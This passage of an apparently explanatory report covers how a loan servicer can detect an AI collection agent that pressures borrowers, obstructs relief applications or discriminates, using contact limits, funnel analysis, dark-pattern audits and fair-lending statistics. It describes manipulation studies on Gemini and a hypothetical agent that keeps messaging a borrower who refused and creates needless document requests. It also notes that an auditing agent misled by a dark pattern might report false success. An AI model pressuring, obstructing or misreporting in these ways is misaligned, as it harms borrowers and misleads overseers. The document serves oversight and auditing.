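Experiments with people give less support to the idea. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence their views and choices on public policy, finance or health. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and in another gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not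 consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The results also differed between topics and countries, so a servicer could not assume that the agent with the most manipulative phrases put borrowers under the most pressure.

Counts of contacts are also only a rough guide to pressure, but they at least measure something that the servicer controls and can reduce.

### Measuring Ana's week

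Suppose Ana's 35 contacts came as one call, two emails and two texts a day. Each evening, the call, one email and one text arrived within 15 minutes of each other. On the third night, after that day's contacts, Ana texted that she could not pay before the end of the month. The agent sent the same reminders for four more days.

The servicer compares her week with those of borrowers who were equally far behind last year, and sets each new limit at the level that only 1% of them exceeded. The limits here are invented:

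| Measure | Ana | Limit | When Ana exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls about one debt in seven days | 7 | 7 | Never |
| Contacts of any kind in seven days | 35 | 18 | Day 4 |
| Most contacts within one hour | 3 | 2 | Day 1 |
| Contacts in the four days after a refusal | 20 | 6 | Day 5 |

The legal limit on calls never triggers an alarm. The limit on all contacts triggers one on day 4, four days before Ana pays, and the count of contacts after her refusal triggers another on day 5. The cluster on day 1 is weaker evidence, because a call followed by a written summary can be reasonable.

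Each of these limits would flag about 1% of borrowers even if the agent behaved like last year's staff. With 10,000 accounts, that is about 100 files per measure in a typical week. Someone should therefore read the file when an alarm is raised, and would easily find Ana's text and the 20 identical requests that followed it.

The servicer can't tell from Ana's file alone whether the agent is targeting borrowers in hardship, so it would have to compare groups. If borrowers with a recorded hardship received 12 contacts a week while others with the same arrears received six, the agent might have learned that people in difficulty give in sooner. The extra messages might also have been about payment relief, so a reviewer would need to know what they were for.

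### When is persistence good service?

A borrower may welcome a call that exceeds the limit. In one of the CFPB's examples, a payment under an agreed plan fails, and the creditor will charge a late fee unless the borrower pays by the next day. The collector cannot waive the fee, so it calls to warn the borrower, although the two spoke only three days earlier. The CFPB counts this warning in the collector's favour. It does not do the same for a call about a "one-time only" discount that supposedly expires the next day if the collector could have offered a similar discount all month.

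Stopping too soon can also be a failure. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots with a simulated user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots suggested help at first. The average number of refusals after which they suggested it again ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

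A monitor that treated persistence as pressure would rate Gemini worst, yet the researchers consider it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal. They were also dissatisfied with repetition. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked what was stopping them, a question that responds to the refusal. The servicer's agent could have done the same by asking Ana what she could afford or offering her a pause.

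Repayment figures cannot show whether persistence helped. Choi and colleagues found that borrowers first contacted by an AI caller had repaid 1% less of the late payment a year later than borrowers called only by humans. That difference matters to a lender, but Ana's payment counts as a success by the same measure.

Complaints can miss the most effective pressure. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the six companion replies and asked how they would react. On a 100-point scale, their intention to quit the app averaged 74 after a reply that pretended to hold the user back by force, compared with 46 after a neutral goodbye. It averaged 43 after the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest in the earlier experiment. That reply also made people no more likely to criticise the app to others.

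People may not notice the pressure. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people hold two conversations with an AI scripted to use manipulative tactics. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% of them flagged none of the manipulative ones. Those who received no help followed 71.7% of the recommendations the AI steered them toward. Brief warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%, but didn't make people noticeably better at flagging the manipulation. The groups had only about 30 people each, and human coders did not always find the scripted tactics in the conversations, so participants may sometimes have been right not to flag a message. Even so, few complaints are poor evidence that an agent is treating people well.

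A high complaint count can also be misleading. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and blamed the increase on credit repair firms and social media influencers abusing the system. According to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*, the bureau also plans to stop publishing complaint narratives, which will make it harder for outsiders to separate real patterns from noise.

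Refusals are more useful because they arrive during the campaign and don't require the borrower to recognise manipulation, but an agent has to store them in a usable form. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) compared companion and assistant programs and found that the same "no" could become a short pause, a lasting rule or a private note about the relationship. In the assistant Leon, a language model decides whether a reply is a refusal, and it could mistake "maybe later" for a refusal or miss that it was one. The servicer can reduce that risk by keeping the borrower's exact words with the label so that a reviewer can check whether the label is right.

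Knowing who is vulnerable could help distinguish service from exploitation, but the people most at risk may be the least likely to identify themselves. In the AI Watchdog experiment, participants who trusted AI more followed more of the steered recommendations (correlation 0.22) and reported less awareness of the manipulation (correlation −0.33), though both correlations were modest. A servicer that waits for borrowers to say they feel pressured would tend to miss such people, so it also needs to check its files for signs of vulnerability, such as a lost job or an earlier request for relief.

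## How can obstruction be detected when every step is legitimate?

Ana paid because the servicer's agent contacted her too often. The 800 borrowers who abandoned their applications for payment relief did so because getting relief from the agent took too much work. Obstruction is the accumulated burden of a process that makes people give up on something they want. That burden can include extra steps, repeated requests for documents, delays, transfers between departments, and dead ends such as an upload link that never works. A supervisor could defend most of these one at a time, so the evidence has to come from the process as a whole.

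### Dark patterns and sludge

Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks that make people buy or sign up for things they didn't mean to, as Mathur, Acar and colleagues recount in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019). Researchers have since proposed many ways to classify them. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, use five broad categories:

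- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be.
- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays important information.
- Interface interference makes some options more prominent than others.
- Forced action requires people to do something extra before they can continue.
- Social engineering presents information in a way that makes a particular choice more likely.

*A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024) divides obstruction further into accounts that people cannot delete, dead ends, forced waiting periods and "privacy mazes", in which people must search several pages to find one setting. The servicer's agent would create a forced waiting period if it told borrowers to wait 30 days before reapplying.

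Many dark patterns involve a false or misleading statement, such as a fake claim that stock is low, which a check of individual messages could catch. Obstruction usually involves no such statement. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a presentation to California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) listed obstruction and nagging among the dark patterns that rarely or never involve fraud. A rule against deception would therefore miss most obstruction.

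Behavioural scientists use a related word, sludge, for needless friction in a process, including paperwork, waiting and screen design, whether or not anyone intended it. Definitions of obstruction differ on whether it must be intentional, and a monitor can measure only how difficult a task is, not intent. Ersoy and colleagues define obstruction only by whether the task is harder than necessary, while the US Federal Trade Commission has described it as intentional.

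### Measuring a process from start to finish

Suppose another 2,000 borrowers apply for relief the following month, and the agent takes them through five steps. At each step, 15% of the remaining applicants give up.

| Step | Applicants who start it | Applicants who give up | Share of the original 2,000 who remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | 2,000 | 300 | 85% |
| Payslips | 1,700 | 255 | 72% |
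| Bank statement | 1,445 | 217 | 61% |
| Fresh payslips | 1,228 | 184 | 52% |
| Signed letter about hardship | 1,044 | 157 | 44% |

Only 887 applicants finish, because each of the five steps keeps 85% of the applicants who reach it, and 0.85⁵ is about 0.44. If the servicer had set an alarm for any step that lost more than 20% of applicants, it would never have gone off. For 85% of applicants to finish all five steps, each step would have to keep about 97% of them.

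Each step drives away the same share of the people who reach it, even though the number who give up falls from 300 at the first step to 157 at the last. That fall could make the later requests look less harmful than they are. If the servicer dropped the request for fresh payslips and the other rates stayed the same, 1,044 people would finish instead of 887.

Completion rates depend on how the servicer counts unfinished applications. An agent that replies slowly can leave hundreds of them "pending", and a report that covers only closed cases would omit them. The servicer should instead track each month's applicants for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and count how many received a decision. It should also measure the time to completion and separate days spent waiting for the borrower from those spent waiting for the agent.

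Repeat requests for the same item are often the clearest sign of a problem. Some happen because of the borrower, who may have sent an unreadable photograph of a payslip. Others result from the agent's timing, such as when payslips expire because the agent was slow to ask for a bank statement. If the log records why the agent asked again, the servicer can count the repeats caused by the agent separately. Requesting both documents on the first day can often prevent them.

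Another measure compares the effort of leaving with the effort of joining. Strahilevitz calls this a symmetry principle and cites a California rule that opting out of the sale of personal data may not take more steps than opting back in. Borrowers don't join payment relief as they would a subscription, so the servicer can instead compare requesting relief with choosing the option it would prefer them to take. If a borrower can agree to a full repayment plan in two steps but needs five to request a pause, the ratio is 2.5. The servicer should also compare the time each option takes, because one click takes a second and finding a bank statement may take an evening.

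### How much difference do a few extra steps make?

Strahilevitz and Jamie Luguri tested dark patterns on large samples of American adults. In their first experiment, participants answered questions about privacy and then learned that the researchers had supposedly signed them up for a data protection plan, with a monthly fee after a free trial. The researchers randomly varied how hard it was to decline:

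- In the control group, 11% accepted the plan.
- With mild dark patterns, such as a "recommended" label on the button to accept, 26% did.
- With aggressive dark patterns, 42% did. These participants saw the same first two screens as the mild group, but those who kept declining then had to get through several more, some with a ten-second countdown.

If people who quit the experiment partway through count as having declined, the acceptance rates for the mild and aggressive versions are 25% and 37%. The 12-point difference comes from the additional screens, though not all of it is due to the delay. On one screen, choosing "No, cancel" accepted the plan, which probably confused some people.

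The aggressive version made people angry, but only those who declined the plan were in a worse mood than participants who had faced no dark patterns. Complaints would therefore come mostly from people who had refused. The servicer could have a similar problem if it surveyed only borrowers who received a decision, because it would miss everyone who had given up.

A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested individual techniques. Obstruction had no significant effect on participants' mood. Raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 had no significant effect on acceptance, which suggests that people were not weighing the offer carefully. Dark patterns had a larger effect on people with less education. Acceptance rose from 7.2% to 17.8% among those with no more than a high school diploma, and from 17.8% to 22% among graduates. Obstruction can therefore affect people unequally even if the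 agent sends everyone the same requests.

These participants were taking a survey and had little at stake. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) ran a field experiment in which people installed a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie notices they saw on real websites. In the preliminary results, hiding the options behind one extra click was the most effective dark pattern, and purely visual changes had smaller effects. Most people care much more about a loan payment than about cookies, so borrowers would probably tolerate more steps, but each step at the servicer requires much more work than a click.

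### Amazon Prime

In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon over its Prime subscription, which people could join with one or two clicks. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the cancellation process on a computer, and at least eight pages and eight clicks on a phone. Amazon called the process "Iliad", introduced it in 2016 and kept it largely unchanged in the United States until April 2023.

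To cancel an Amazon membership, a customer first had to find the membership page and press "End Membership", which opened a page about the benefits they had used instead of cancelling. The next page offered other prices, including a student discount. The last page had five options, and only the final one cancelled the membership immediately. Most of these pages contained information a customer might want. The FTC itself said that Amazon had designed them to inform people about the benefits they would lose and other ways to pay. It objected that the process as a whole stopped many people who intended to cancel.

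Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process, according to internal documents obtained by Insider. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as improvements to Prime, or distinguish customers who gave up from those who changed their minds after reading about the benefits.

Amazon settled in September 2025, two days after opening arguments. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and the FTC estimated that 35 million customers had been affected. According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), neither the company nor the two executives named in the suit admitted guilt. Amazon said it worked hard to make joining and cancelling simple.

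The settlement does not specify how many steps are too many. The case also covered claims that Amazon had enrolled people without their consent, and the FTC objected to individual design choices, such as warning icons beside the option to cancel. But the order does set a standard for the whole cancellation process. Customers must be able to cancel by the same method they used to sign up, and cancelling must not be difficult, costly or time-consuming.

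The refunds cover people who tried and failed to cancel between June 2019 and June 2025 (Dabo, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5bn over Prime sign-up and cancellation practices*). A company can use its own records to measure this kind of obstruction by counting everyone who started to cancel but was still a member afterwards. The servicer can likewise count borrowers who asked for relief and never received a decision.

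### Looking for obstruction from outside

Regulators and researchers rarely have a company's records, so they have to go through its processes themselves. In 2019, Mathur and colleagues did this with a program that acted like a shopper. It visited 53,180 product pages on 11,286 shopping sites, tried to put items in the basket and went to checkout. Software then grouped similar text, and researchers read the groups to find dark patterns. They found 1,818 examples on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites visited.

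Only 31 of those examples were subscriptions that were hard to cancel, while 632 were messages about low stock. The low count doesn't show that obstruction was rare, because the program followed the steps of a purchase and never tried to leave a service. It also analysed only text, so the researchers described their total as a lower bound. An audit of the loan servicer would miss obstruction in the same way if it tested how easily borrowers could pay but never applied for relief.

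A 2024 review by the FTC and international networks of consumer authorities found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined, and several in 67%, according to Ersoy and colleagues. The review included apps and used different methods, so the increase from 11% is not evidence of a trend. These are also only possible dark patterns, since a reviewer may not know why a company chose a suspicious design.

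Looking at one screen at a time can miss how the steps build on each other. *Deception by Design* (2026) followed a hurried customer's path through the 12 steps of a McDonald's ordering kiosk. The researchers labelled the dark patterns on each screen, then traced how they recurred across screens. This analysis takes a lot of time, so researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do it.

### Can AI agents audit a process?

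Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) used a GPT-5 agent to audit the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, for dark patterns in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*. Californians have a legal right to see the personal data that companies hold about them, and the agent had to find out how to request it from each broker. At each site, it looked for the privacy policy, found the request form, explored it without submitting it, and reported whether any of eight dark patterns were present.

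People had already examined 100 of the sites by hand, so the researchers could score the agent's answers. With only definitions of the eight patterns, the agent was right about whether a pattern was present 70.8% of the time. With worked examples and instructions to reason step by step, its accuracy rose to 86.7%. It then found 74.4% of the patterns that people had identified, and 88% of the patterns it reported were real. The researchers based some of the worked examples on the same 100 sites, so the agent might be less accurate on unfamiliar sites.

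Its performance depended on how widely the evidence was spread:

| Pattern | Share of cases found | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary steps | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Barriers, such as excessive identity checks | 85.7% | 91.3% |
| Instructions scattered over several pages | 72.7% | 61.5% |
| Hidden information | 40.5% | 85.0% |

An unnecessary step is usually visible on one page. The agent had to remember what it had read on earlier pages to recognise scattered instructions, and then judge whether the whole arrangement was confusing. Hidden information was often inside a section that the agent had not expanded. People find some of these judgements difficult too. The two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.52 on their first 20 sites, which rose to 0.74 on the next 20 after they discussed their disagreements.

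These scores cover only the sites where the agent completed its exploration. It reported completing 95% of the 100 hand-checked sites, but a stricter check put the figure at 87%. If the sites it failed to complete had dark patterns at the same rate as the others, it found about 65% of all the patterns (0.87 × 0.744). It completed 81% of all 456 sites. About half of the failures came from technical faults or security measures such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. In another 10% of failures, the agent couldn't find a way to make a request. The researchers excluded those sites because they couldn't tell whether the site or the agent was at fault, so the study may have left out some of the most obstructive sites.

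Newer models would probably do better at combining clues from several pages. But the study's agent never submitted a request, so even a better model could not have observed slow replies or demands for further documents. The servicer's applicants faced both only after they had applied. To detect these, an auditor would have to submit test applications and follow them for weeks. The servicer could do this with fictional accounts that it exempts from CAPTCHAs. A website shows most visitors similar pages, but an agent can ask each borrower for different documents, so the servicer would need many accounts.

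Agents are also poor substitutes for people when measuring how many would give up. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents and people on 16 dark patterns and noted that people often abandon a frustrating task. The researchers had to tell some agents explicitly that they could stop. An agent that supplies five documents without quitting can be used to count the steps in a process, but only records of real applicants can show how many of them quit.

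Dark patterns may also deceive the auditing agent that is supposed to report them. Ersoy and colleagues tested six web agents with models from 2025 or earlier and found that a single dark pattern succeeded against them 41% of the time on average. An agent sent to cancel a subscription might accept a "pause" instead and report success, so auditors should check the account to confirm the result.

### When is friction useful?

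The servicer has good reasons to ask for documents, since some applicants misstate their income and relief given to them costs the lenders money. A short delay can also help borrowers, for example by giving them time to read that interest will keep building up during a pause. Sun and colleagues found that their agent had difficulty telling justified steps from obstructive ones, because an identity check may prevent fraud at one company and be excessive at another. They suggested that an auditing agent record the facts separately from its judgement and mark borderline cases as uncertain.

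Checking whether a company treats opposite choices symmetrically helps with some of these cases. Under Strahilevitz's principle, a company that asks "Are you sure?" when people decline an offer should also ask when they accept it. If the servicer warns borrowers about the cost of a pause, it should warn them equally clearly about the cost of a repayment plan they may not be able to afford. Strahilevitz accepts that not every design needs to be symmetrical. A request for relief carries a risk of fraud that a payment doesn't, so it is fairer to compare the request with another decision that carries a similar risk. If the same lenders approve new loans on one set of payslips, fraud prevention is a weak explanation for requiring two sets before a three-month pause.

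The most direct test is to remove a step for some applicants at random. Suppose the servicer requires fresh payslips from 500 applicants and waives them for another 500. It later checks the income of everyone who finished, using payroll records. The figures are invented:

| | Fresh payslips required | Fresh payslips waived |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Finished the application | 425 | 490 |
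| Found ineligible from the payslips | 4 | – |
| Found ineligible in the later check | 1 | 9 |

The requirement caused about 65 more people to give up. The payslips exposed four ineligible applicants, but counting only those four would understate the requirement's value, because it can also deter people who know they don't qualify. Nine ineligible people finished without the requirement and five with it, so it probably deterred about four. In total, it kept out about eight ineligible applicants and drove away about 61 eligible ones.

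Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a mistaken approval costs the lenders and how much losing a pause harms a borrower. The estimate of eight is uncertain because it comes from so few cases, and the servicer would need a larger trial to get a more precise one. But the trial lets the servicer judge the request by an estimate of what it achieves and whom it excludes, rather than by whether it sounds reasonable.

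The same method works for friction meant to inform people. Amazon could have shown its Prime benefits page to a random half of cancelling customers. If the page helped customers choose better, those who stayed because of it should have kept using Prime. If many of them returned to cancel within a month or two, or kept paying without using Prime, the page probably just wore them down.

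## How can discrimination be found in records of decisions that each look defensible?

The loan servicer's agent approved 60% of group A's applicants for payment relief and 40% of group B's, with a true and approved reason for every refusal. Lenders and regulators look for discrimination in such records with fair-lending analysis, which treats the decisions as one body of data:

1. Choose an outcome, such as approval, and decide whose outcomes to count.
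2. Identify each applicant's group.
3. Compare the groups' rates.
4. Check whether legitimate factors, such as income, explain the difference.
5. Read matched files, which belong to similar applicants from different groups.
6. Look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a rule that meets the same business need with a smaller gap.

### Comparing approval rates

The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the most favoured group's rate. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 48% of another, the ratio is 48/60, or 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from hiring guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, and lenders later began using it. This lender only just passes, since with 100 applicants in each group, one more refusal in the less favoured group would lower the ratio to 0.78.

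The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so analysts also use a two-proportion test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the approval rate for both groups combined, here 54%. The denominator is the typical gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying probability of approval. With 100 people per group it is about 0.070, so z is 0.12/0.070, or about 1.7. With 1,000 per group it is about 0.022, and z is about 5.4.

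If the groups had equal chances, a gap of at least 12 points would appear about 9% of the time in the smaller sample and less than one time in a million in the larger one. Analysts usually call a result statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance 5% of the time.

| People per group | Approval rates | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% and 30% | 0.50 | 1.3 |
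| 100 | 60% and 48% | 0.80 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 60% and 48% | 0.80 | 5.4 |
| 100,000 | 60% and 59% | 0.98 | 4.6 |

The ratio measures how large a gap is, while z measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance. In the top row, one group's rate is half the other's, but the difference is only three people. The gap in the bottom row is almost certainly real, but it is only one percentage point. A lender that used only the ratio would investigate chance differences in small branches, and one that used only z would eventually find a "significant" gap in almost any large portfolio.

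A confidence interval shows both the size of a gap and the uncertainty about it. With 100 people per group, the data are compatible with a true gap from about −2 to 26 points. With 1,000 per group, the range is about 8 to 16 points.

For the servicer's 800 decisions in group A and 400 in group B, the ratio is 0.67 and z is about 6.5. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although a servicer that ran the test every month would need to allow for occasional false alarms.

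### Choosing what to count

The ratio can change greatly if the analyst counts refusals instead of approvals. Suppose a lender approves 98% of one group and 92% of another. The ratio of approvals is 0.94, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, but the second group's refusal rate is four times the first's. Counting refusals instead of approvals changes only the sign of z.

The measured disparity also depends on which applicants are counted. The servicer's approval rates of 60% for group A and 40% for group B cover only the 1,200 applicants who received a decision. Another 800 gave up while the agent was asking for documents. If the original 2,000 applicants included 1,100 from group A and 900 from group B, then 300 people in group A gave up (27%), compared with 500 in group B (56%). As a share of everyone who applied, approvals would be 44% in group A and 18% in group B. The ratio of group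 B's approval rate to group A's would fall from 0.67 to 0.41, so an analysis of decided cases alone would miss much of the disparity.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending, covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", so approvals are only one place to look. The servicer can also compare price, delay and paperwork. These figures are invented:

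| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received three or more document requests | 27% | 45% |
| Median days from application to decision | 12 | 19 |
| Average interest added during a three-month pause, per $1,000 owed | $22 | $27 |

The two-proportion test works for the document requests and gives a z of about 8.4. To compare interest, the servicer can divide the difference between the averages by its standard error, the amount by which that difference would typically vary from sample to sample. For delays, a median is better than an average, which a few applications that take months would distort. The comparison also has to include pending applications, or it will miss the slowest cases.

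Each outcome can differ between the groups for innocent reasons. Group B may get more document requests because more of its members are self-employed. The servicer collects for several lenders, whose contracts may set different interest rates for a pause, so it should compare borrowers with the same lender. If group B still waits a week longer in such comparisons, the servicer should check what the agent did during that week.

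### When nobody recorded the group

A servicer may not know its borrowers' race or ethnicity. A common substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's group from their surname and address. With two groups, the calculation is:

probability of group B = (s × b) / [(s × b) + (1 − s) × a]

Here s is the share of people with that surname who belong to group B, while b and a are the shares of group B and group A members who live in that neighbourhood. Suppose 70% of people with a borrower's surname belong to group B, but members of group A are three times as likely as members of group B to live in the borrower's neighbourhood. The probability that the borrower belongs to group B is then 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 3), or 44%. The formula assumes that, within a group, a person's surname has no connection with where they live.

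The servicer can assign each borrower to the likelier group or keep the probabilities and count this borrower as 0.44 of a person in group B. Either way, errors affect the measured gap. Suppose the servicer assigns people to groups and gets 80% of each group right:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Errors unrelated to approval | 58% | 47% | 0.81 |
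| Errors related to neighbourhood wealth | 63% | 38% | 0.61 |

In the second row, errors mix the groups and shrink the measured gap from 20 points to 11, which is small enough to pass the four-fifths rule. In the third row, the method correctly identifies mostly those members of group B who live in poorer neighbourhoods, where the agent approves fewer people from either group. It misclassifies group B's better-off members as group A, so the measured gap grows to 25 points. The method is equally accurate in both cases, so the servicer can't tell from an overall accuracy figure whether the measured gap is too small or too large.

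The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* (August 2026) calls BISG "dodgy" and quotes a senator's letter about its "high error rates for racial minorities". The FTC objects that investigators first infer people's race and then infer discrimination from the result. Inferring race adds uncertainty, but it can hide a disparity as well as create one. If some borrowers have stated their race, as many mortgage applicants do, the servicer can compare BISG's estimates with their answers and check whether the errors are related to approval.

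Lenders also worry about the legal risk of estimating race. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) ended disparate-impact liability under ECOA. In comments on the rule, some lenders asked the bureau to confirm that they could still use estimates of race to check their own compliance. The bureau declined because it thought adequate guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

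### Which differences should the analysis remove?

Two groups may differ in income, arrears or other things that a lender may fairly consider. Regression estimates how much of the gap remains between applicants who are alike in those respects. For a yes-or-no outcome such as approval, analysts often use logistic regression:

log-odds of approval = constant + (g × group B) + (c₁ × income) + (c₂ × arrears) + …

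"Group B" is 1 for that group's members and 0 for everyone else. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of approval to the chance of refusal. If g is negative, group B's members have lower odds of approval than group A's members with the same income and arrears. If g is close to zero, the listed factors account for the gap in approvals.

The result depends on which factors the analyst includes. Suppose the servicer splits its decisions by the length of the applicant's credit record:

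| Credit record | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 448 of 640 (70%) | 112 of 160 (70%) |
| Short | 32 of 160 (20%) | 48 of 240 (20%) |
| All applicants | 480 of 800 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

With this control, the 20-point gap disappears. The servicer could truthfully report that the agent treats people with similar credit records alike. But short records have no bearing on risk in this example, so the control hides the factor that was keeping group B out. The local check in the simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues had the same weakness.

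Controlling for a legitimate factor can also fail to remove its effect if the factor is measured inaccurately. Suppose instead that the agent judges only whether borrowers can afford the reduced payments. It approves 90% of those who can and 10% of those who can't, whatever their group. If 62.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B can afford the payments, the approval rates are again 60% and 40%. Now suppose the analyst's record of affordability is right only 80% of the time. Among people with the same recorded affordability, the groups' approval rates still differ by 13 percentage points, so the analyst would find an "unexplained" disparity even though the agent treated both groups alike.

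Real figures have the same ambiguity. Rouzer writes that, as of 2023, lenders denied mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Those three factors therefore do not fully explain the gap, but the lenders may have considered something else that the analysis left out. The FTC, quoting Justice Thomas, objects more broadly that a disparity at an institution may reflect differences that exist outside it.

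Adding every available control can therefore hide discrimination. The analyst should ask whether each factor predicts repayment and whether the agent itself produced it. For example, the number of documents an applicant failed to supply depends partly on how many the agent requested, so controlling for it could hide obstruction. The servicer can report the gap with and without each disputed factor to show which ones the conclusion depends on.

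It is harder to tell whether short credit records predict missed payments, because the servicer sees how people cope with reduced payments only if it approves them. The few applicants with short records who got relief may have been unusually strong in other ways. The servicer could approve a random sample of the rest and see whether they miss payments.

### Reading files and looking for another rule

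A regression cannot include everything in an application, so reviewers also compare individual files. They might find that the agent accepted a blurred payslip from one borrower but refused another borrower with the same income and arrears because their payslip was blurred.

Language models give varying answers, so reviewers who look only for pairs in which the member of group A was approved and the member of group B was refused will always find some. They need to choose the pairs before looking at the results and count differences in both directions. Suppose they match 200 pairs, and in 60 of them only one borrower got relief. If group made no difference, that borrower should be from group A in about 30 of the 60. If the borrower was from group A in 42 and group B in 18, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Records rarely contain perfect matches,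 which is one reason to run a matched-set audit, an experiment with cases that are identical except for one signal.

Reviewers would not find the problem with credit records even by matching files carefully, because the agent applies that rule equally to both groups. To find it, the servicer has to compare the rule with alternatives. Suppose it ranks applicants by how reliably they paid this loan before their difficulties began, and approves the same total of 640. It then approves 57% of group A and 46% of group B, a ratio of 0.81, and expects no more missed payments than before. Keeping the old rule would then be hard to justify on business grounds.

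The expected number of missed payments is an estimate, and it is less certain for people the old rule would have refused. A servicer that tries hundreds of rules may also pick one that looks good by luck, so it should test its choice on applications it did not use in the search.

Critics of disparate impact also object to the search, because the servicer would be choosing a rule partly for its effect on different groups, even if it then applied that rule to everyone in the same way. Supporters see an important difference between replacing a rule that doesn't predict repayment and changing one person's result because of their race. The CFPB sided with the critics and wrote that it was concerned lenders might avoid policies that widen access to credit because of how those policies affect protected groups.

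### US law in late 2026

Changes in the law don't affect the results of the statistical tests, but they have changed the legal consequences of a disparity. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral policy that disadvantages one group more than others. Under the old official commentary on Regulation B, which implements ECOA, a lender could answer a disparate-impact claim by showing that its practice met a legitimate business need that no less unequal method could reasonably meet as well.

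Since 21 July, the regulation has prohibited a neutral criterion only if it acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage a group. Group B's applicants could have asked under the old commentary whether short credit records predicted missed payments. They would now have to show that the servicer used credit records in order to exclude them.

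The CFPB based the change on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has looked for language about effects when deciding whether other laws allow disparate-impact claims. It found such language in the Fair Housing Act, which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the bureau reads that phrase as banning only intentional discrimination.

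Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also noted that in 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act that has no such wording about effects. The bureau answered that this section contains an exemption that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has nothing similar.

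The courts have not settled whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. By the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds, and it has never ruled on the question.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts developers' association challenged the rule in Massachusetts federal court on 29 October. They also oppose its new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. This is the second suit against the change, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

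When the FTC gave up disparate-impact claims on 7 August, it also said that its general power over unfair business practices does not cover discrimination at all. It loosened or otherwise changed the compliance duties in three Biden-era settlements, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. The FTC will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending, and its statement does not override state law.

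The four-fifths rule is still in place, but the federal government is dismantling it. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a test has an adverse impact, the guidelines require the employer to show through a formal study that it is related to the job, as Mondaq explains. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

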